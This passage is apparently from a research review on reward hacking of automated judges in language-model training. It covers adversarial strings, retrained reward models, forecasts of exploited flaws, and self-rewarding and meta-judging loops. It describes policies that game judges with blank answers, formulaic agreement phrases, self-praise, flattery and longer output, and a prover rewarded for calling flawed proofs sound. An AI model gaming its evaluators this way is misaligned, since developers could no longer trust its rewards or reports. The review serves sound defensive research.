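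The researchers searched for strings that would fool six general-purpose models on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string fooled the model on more than 90% of the questions. This is a worst case, because each pool contained up to thousands of strings and each string replaced the whole answer. Zhao's repair had greatly reduced the weakness but not removed it. Strings from the search still fooled Zhao's published 7B judge on 2% to 10% of questions, although none did when added to the end of a real but wrong solution.

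Li and colleagues then retrained the judge, Qwen3-30B, on strings from their search. They trained a small policy on mathematics problems ten times with the original judge and ten times with the retrained one, and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000.

| | Original judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted per run, on average | 655 | 42 |
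| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Accuracy of the policy's answers | 15.4% | 19.0% |

On school mathematics, collapsed runs fell from three in ten to none. Most of the wrong answers that the original judge accepted were blank. The retrained judge rejected nearly all of these too, although the search had not supplied blank answers as examples. The retraining therefore also worked against a related trick that the policy found by itself.

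Resistance to known strings is still a poor guide to what will happen in training. General-Verifier accepted strings from the search on fewer than 4% of questions, but all five policies trained against it collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge generated one itself and accepted it.

A simpler fix worked in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents. During training, an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept it by mistake. The researchers added a general check on the output's style and saw no further hacking in their follow-up experiments.

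### Searching for failures in rounds

Repairing one weakness in a judge may leave others, so some developers repeat the search after each repair. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, the attacker, to find answers that a reward model overrates. Their judges were reward models that output a single score rather than a written verdict.

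The attacker looks for answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. For such answers, its reward is

*s*₁ − *λs*₂,

where *s*₁ is the target's score, *s*₂ is the second model's score and *λ* is a weight of about 10. If both models give an answer 2, the attacker earns −18. If the target gives it 2 and the other gives it −1, the attacker earns 12.

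The attacks worked on three leading reward models. Human raters agreed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of the attacks. One model overrated answers that merely repeated the request, another overlooked nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the third favoured text without punctuation.

In each round, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker could no longer find failures. Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one, but their best performance was only slightly higher. The procedure took about three times as much compute as ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results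 worse.

A judge can still be flawed even if the attacker finds nothing. The attacker is rewarded when the two reward models disagree, so it will miss any answer that both overrate. Panels have the same weakness. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) instead uses the reward model to guide a search for its own failures.

In Li's and Bukharin's experiments, the judge also stopped changing once the policy's training began. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automated judges for robots, warns that a one-time correction stops working after the next round of training, because the policy moves towards behaviour that the judge still gets wrong. It recommends also scoring the policy with judges that were not used in its training.

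### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A developer who finds hundreds of flaws can use Lyu and colleagues' product of two rates, described in the first section, to rank them by importance before training starts.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer, most of them from Huang's experiments and one from Zhao's. To measure a judge's weakness, they gave it one example of each kind on 471 mathematics problems and counted how often it accepted them. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the policy and counted how often each kind appeared. They used the two rates to calculate how many rewards per step each kind should earn at the start.

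They planted the flaws at three rates, rotating the rates so that a flaw common in one run was rare in another. Each run lasted 300 steps. They counted a flaw as exploited when the percentage of wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted rose by at least five points in two consecutive checks.

The researchers recorded their scores before training. They ran two further tests, one with a rule that blocked one of the flaws and another with only two planted flaws. The table shows how often each score identified the first flaw the policy exploited.

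| Runs in which a flaw was exploited | Product of the rates | Judge's rate alone | Policy's rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 runs with one flaw blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two flaws planted | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The two smaller tests make the single rates look worse than they would in general, because the researchers chose cases where the scores disagreed. The product also did much better in the main runs, which are a fairer comparison.

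The product also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. If *x* is the expected number of rewards per step, the fitted formula is

step ≈ 281 / *x*^1.03.

A flaw that earns two rewards per step should take over at about step 138, and one that earns four at about step 68. In the ten runs of the two smaller tests, all nine flaws that the product had correctly identified took over within the predicted range, from about half the predicted step to nearly twice it. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a flaw that started below 1.92 rewards per step. This threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs on three judges that had not been used to set it.

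*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also measured errors before training, on a task where a model explains decisions made by coded rules. Its 4-billion-parameter policy exploited two checkers that accepted too readily, and exploiting one of them lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment.

### Choosing which failures to train on

In two of Lyu's runs, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B and the policy had two planted flaws. The policy wrote the first flaw in about 2.5% of its answers and the second in about 0.6%. The judge accepted the first 69% of the time and the second 86% of the time. The first was therefore expected to earn three times as many rewards, and the policy exploited it by step 40 in both runs. A developer looking only at the judge's acceptance rates would repair the second flaw first.

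Repairing only the first flaw would also be risky, because in both runs the second flaw later took over, at step 50 in one and step 170 in the other, although it had started below the threshold of 1.92. Once most answers in a group use a flaw that passes 69% of the time, one that passes 86% of the time has an advantage. The forecast covers only the first flaw to be exploited.

Blocking only the highest-scoring flaw delays exploitation very little if other flaws score nearly as high. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the policy had exploited in two of the main runs, the policy exploited another flaw instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. A developer should therefore repair every flaw with a high score, then measure again.

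The forecast is useful for setting priorities, but the retraining data probably needs to be broader than the highest-scoring cases. Li and colleagues sorted their strings into nine kinds and retrained Omni-Judge, a judge based on Llama, on different selections. Before retraining, unseen strings fooled it on 30% of questions. Training on the ten strings that had worked on the most questions raised this to 98%, while training on ten that covered all nine kinds lowered it to 4%. Each result comes from a single training run. Neither group tried using a forecast to decide which kinds of failure to include and then covering each kind with varied examples.

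Making such a forecast would also require a way to recognise the failure. Lyu's software counted an answer as a trick only if it contained no real mathematical work, so the forecast doesn't cover persuasive wrong solutions. Measuring the two rates for those would require ground truth.

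## Training a model to evaluate its own work

A judge that stays fixed, as the repaired ones did in Li's and Bukharin's experiments, can fall behind a policy that keeps changing. Some developers therefore train the policy and the judge together, usually as one model in two roles. (One model also had both roles in Zhou's self-play on school mathematics, but nobody trained it to judge.)

As a model gets better at judging its own work, it gives itself more accurate rewards. But there is no fixed standard, so its judging may drift to suit its answers. The reward would then keep rising, and nothing inside the training run would reveal the problem.

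### A model that rewards itself

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers to ordinary requests and on 1,630 examples of judging, which they had selected because the scores agreed with people's rankings. They then ran this loop twice:

1. The model wrote four answers to each new request.
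2. The same model scored every answer out of 5, three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
3. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and used DPO to make the better-scored answer more likely.

On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% before the loop to 20.4% after it. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and saw the same trend.

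The model's judging improved too, but mostly before the loop began. The human-ranked examples raised its agreement with people on pairs of answers from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-rewarding added only three points. A stricter measure is how often an answer the model gave full marks was also the one people ranked highest. This share rose from 41.5% to 44.3% in the first round, then fell to 43.2% in the second.

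Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552. GPT-4 provided the win rates, and model judges tend to favour longer answers, so length may explain some of the apparent gain. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether the loop leads to reward hacking. The model improved little at mathematics, and its accuracy on school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% during the loop. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes weak mathematics as a general problem with these early methods, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

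### Judging the judgements

Yuan's loop did not train the model's judging directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a "meta-judge", which is the same model comparing its own judgements. The model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, wrote seven answers to each request and judged each answer 11 times. The researchers took the answer whose scores varied most, had the model compare its judgements of that answer in pairs, and trained the model to produce judgements like the one that did best.

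They also controlled length with a simple rule: the shortest of the answers with nearly the highest score became the winner, and the longest of those with nearly the lowest became the loser. After four rounds, the average answer was only about 5% longer than at the start. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, compared with 35.5% for the same loop without a meta-judge.

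However, training the judge soon stopped being useful. The meta-judge preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. If the judge gives the same mediocre answer a 3 and then a 5, a meta-judge that always prefers the 5 trains it to give high scores regardless of quality. The judge's average score so rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgement came first. The researchers trained the model's judging in the first two rounds, but only its writing in the last two.

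By the end, the model with a meta-judge agreed with GPT-4 more often than the model without one, by about one percentage point in one test and six in another. Its agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last. The meta-judge had no information that the judge lacked, so it could pass on its biases but could not detect them.

### A prover that grades its own proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a similar structure but first trained every layer of it on experts' marks. The model's task was to write mathematical proofs, which can't be checked against an answer key. When they asked an early version of the model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate judge could easily find flaws.

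They call the judge a verifier. It lists the faults in a proof, then gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for minor errors or missing details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians graded a sample of model-written proofs on this scale. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the verifier's, the verifier earned

reward = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

provided that its output had the right format.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full marks even if the flaw it reports doesn't exist. To prevent this, the researchers also had experts grade the verifier's written analyses, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades. The meta-verifier checks that the reported faults exist and that they justify the score, and its mark is multiplied into the verifier's reward. The average mark for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the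 proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's marks were used both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, so some of the rise may come from analyses that get higher marks without being better.

### What the prover earns

The prover starts as a copy of the verifier. It writes a proof, then its own analysis and grade. Let *s* now be the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ the prover's own grade, and *m* the meta-verifier's mark for the prover's analysis. If the format is right,

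reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*.

The table gives the most that the prover can earn in six cases, with *m* equal to 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't find a proof earns more by saying so than by presenting a faulty proof as sound. It earns the most for a sound proof that it grades accurately, so its best strategy is to look for faults and repair them before it answers.

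However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier accepts a flawed proof, a prover that calls the proof perfect earns 1, while one that noticed the fatal flaw and gave itself 0 would earn at most 0.76. The method therefore depends on the verifier still catching the prover's errors as the prover improves.

Shao and colleagues kept the verifier up to date by generating new training labels automatically. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the faults in each analysis were real. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the vote upheld no reported fault, the proof received 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.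 Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they give no figure.

Repeated analysis works for faults that the model sometimes detects. If each analysis has a one-in-ten chance of catching a particular fault, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. The high correlations between repeated votes in Yang's experiments suggest that analyses by one model are less independent than that. If the model never detects the fault, the proof receives a label of 1, and the verifier then trains on it as an example of sound work.

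The final results suggest that such cases were uncommon. For the hardest problems, the model kept a pool of 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and rewrote the best for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed every check. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from a Chinese olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified the real faults in its proofs.

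This is stronger evidence than a benchmark graded by another model, because the experts were not part of the training loop. But it covers only 24 problems, and Shao and colleagues report no run without the meta-verifier or the self-grading reward, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### Learning to judge from other tasks

Few tasks have experts willing to grade thousands of answers. For Kimi K2, a general-purpose model from 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to transfer judging skill from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. On requests such as creative writing, the model acts as its own critic, ranking its answers by comparing them in pairs against written criteria, some of them designed specifically to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on the policy's latest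 attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards, so that its standards would keep pace with the policy. The assumption is that a critic that learns to recognise bad work in mathematics or code will also judge essays better.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly tested that assumption in *URPO*. They trained one model on three kinds of data at once. On mathematics and code, it earned a reward for correct answers. On sets of answers that people or other models had already ranked, it earned a reward for reproducing the ranking. On open-ended requests, it wrote eight answers, scored them itself, and used those scores as the reward. They left out the open-ended requests for the first 100 steps so that the model would learn to judge answers before its own scores were used as rewards.

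The reward for ranking was Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With three answers there are three pairs, so a ranking with one pair reversed receives a reward of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the combined method slightly outperformed training against a separate judge, scoring 44.8 versus 42.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and averaging 35.7 versus 32.7 on mathematics. In more informative runs, Lu and colleagues left out one kind of data and then tested the model's judging on RewardBench.

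| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 57.2 |
| Checkable problems and self-scored requests | 62.4 |
| Ranked answers and self-scored requests | 84.7 |
| Ranked answers and checkable problems | 85.2 |
| Ranked answers only (the separate judge) | 83.6 |

Without ranked answers from outside, the model barely learned to judge, and it did worse on the safety questions than before training. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model starting from scratch needs outside preference data before it can usefully reward itself. Adding checkable problems to the ranked answers helped a little, which gives Moonshot's approach some support. It tests that approach only in part, because Lu's checkable problems trained only the model's answers, whereas Moonshot used such problems to train the critic.

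The score of 85.2, which the paper also presents as a sign that writing and judging improve each other, comes from a run without open-ended requests. The model never scored its own answers in that run, so the score shows that outside data can train the policy to judge well but leaves open whether self-rewarding improves its judging.

### A late collapse

Lu and colleagues didn't report what happens if such a loop runs for much longer. Rentschler and Roberts (2026) reported this for a simpler loop in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. A small Qwen3 model solved school mathematics problems and then answered the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "yes". They didn't train the model to judge, but training it to solve problems could still change its judging because both roles used the same weights.

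At first, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with an answer key. When the researchers continued training well beyond that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, with the final answer repeated many times or described as "the only logical conclusion". Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, survey respondents' tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given.

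A panel of judges didn't prevent the collapse. The researchers averaged the model's own verdict with those of three fixed models from other developers, but the policy learned to produce phrases that most of them accepted. Accuracy also peaked and then declined under two of the fixed judges they tested alone, so the problem didn't require a changing judge.

Adding a small amount of ground truth did work. When the researchers put the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a random 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable. With only 1%, it declined slightly but did not collapse. Each update used 96 problems, so 1% is about one problem per update.

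The form of the reward may explain why so little was enough, though the experiment didn't test this. Raising the judge's probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only about 0.1 to the reward. If the judge sees the correct answer and its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.001, the reward drops by about 6.8. One exposed answer can therefore cancel the gain from roughly 70 successful deceptions. The researchers also removed GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, so these penalties kept their full size. With a judge that only accepts or rejects, 1% might not be enough.

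### How much outside truth is enough

These experiments don't yield a general figure, because a small amount of ground truth helps only if it affects the behaviour that needs correcting. Rentschler and Roberts chose their checked problems at random and showed the answers only to the judge. Nothing in the policy's input identified the checked problems, so a trick that worked on unchecked problems would sometimes fail on checked ones, and the safest response was to stop using it altogether.

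Moonshot's checks apply to a different kind of task from the one they are meant to protect. A policy can easily tell a geometry problem from a request for a poem, so it could learn to answer the first carefully and flatter the critic in the second. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a task between these two, in which only some parts of a response have a single correct form. Its policy predicts how a software environment will respond to an agent, and it learned to insert praise of its own predictions to raise the judge's score. The researchers based part of the reward on a rule-based check of the parts with one correct form, where praise earned nothing, but this leaves the other parts to the judge.

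A small set of labels can also make a judge seem more accurate than it is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time. A judge that keeps learning from the same few labels could fit them closely while its other verdicts get worse. Fresh labels would reduce that danger, as would keeping some labels out of training.

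*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses outside truth in that second way. The method leaves the model's weights alone and improves the "harness" around it, which consists of its instructions, tools and control code. The same model keeps revising a list of criteria that describe the agent's current weaknesses, then proposes changes to the harness. However persuasive a proposal is, the system adopts it only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by a set margin. The criteria can drift without doing much damage, because a bad criterion produces changes that fail this test. On tasks not used in this process, the average score rose from 44.2% to 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method. The check takes a lot of computation, since every proposal requires a new set of trial runs, and it needs tasks whose success someone can measure.

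The kind of ground truth used in training also matters. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts gave the policy the correct answer along with each problem during training, then a random wrong answer during testing. A policy trained with the answer key learned to justify whatever answer it was given. One trained on its own judgement of whether the reasoning led logically to an answer solved over 80% of the problems despite the false hint. The answer key was a poor way to encourage honest reasoning here, because the policy could earn the reward by copying the answer.

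### Tasks that offer no outside truth

Even when nobody can say which answers are right, a developer can decide whether the judge should change during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) argues for changing it. Its method compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria as new faults or strengths appear, which raised benchmark scores by up to 8 percentage points over fixed, human-written criteria. *Reward Engine* (2026) instead tests a reward against counterexamples, accepts a repair only if earlier cases still pass, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. A model can still hack a frozen reward, but the developer can compare scores from different stages of training because the judge has not become more lenient in between.

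*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic on tasks without an answer key by judging the effect of its advice. A judge sees the original answer, the criticism and the revised answer, and scores whether the criticism identified a real weakness and the revision fixed it. Empty criticism is harder to reward because the judge can check whether the answer improved. But the judge is still a model, and if it scores longer answers higher, a critic that always asks for more detail will appear to help.

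Rentschler and Roberts combined two rewards to train a model to base its answers on a supplied text, even when the text contradicts what the model learned earlier. One reward was for matching the known answers to ordinary reading questions. The other was the model's own judgement of whether the text supported its answer. On a benchmark of misleading texts not used in training, accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% for a model trained on the known answers alone. On the ordinary reading questions, average accuracy was five points lower, and on one dataset it fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. The researchers could measure both the gain and the loss only because the tests had answer keys.

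Wang and colleagues warn that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. For essays or advice, the only outside check may be human readers. If the 1% result carried over to such work, readers would have to grade the answers to about one request per update, which many developers could afford. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a reader's grade is a much weaker check than the correct answer to a school mathematics problem.
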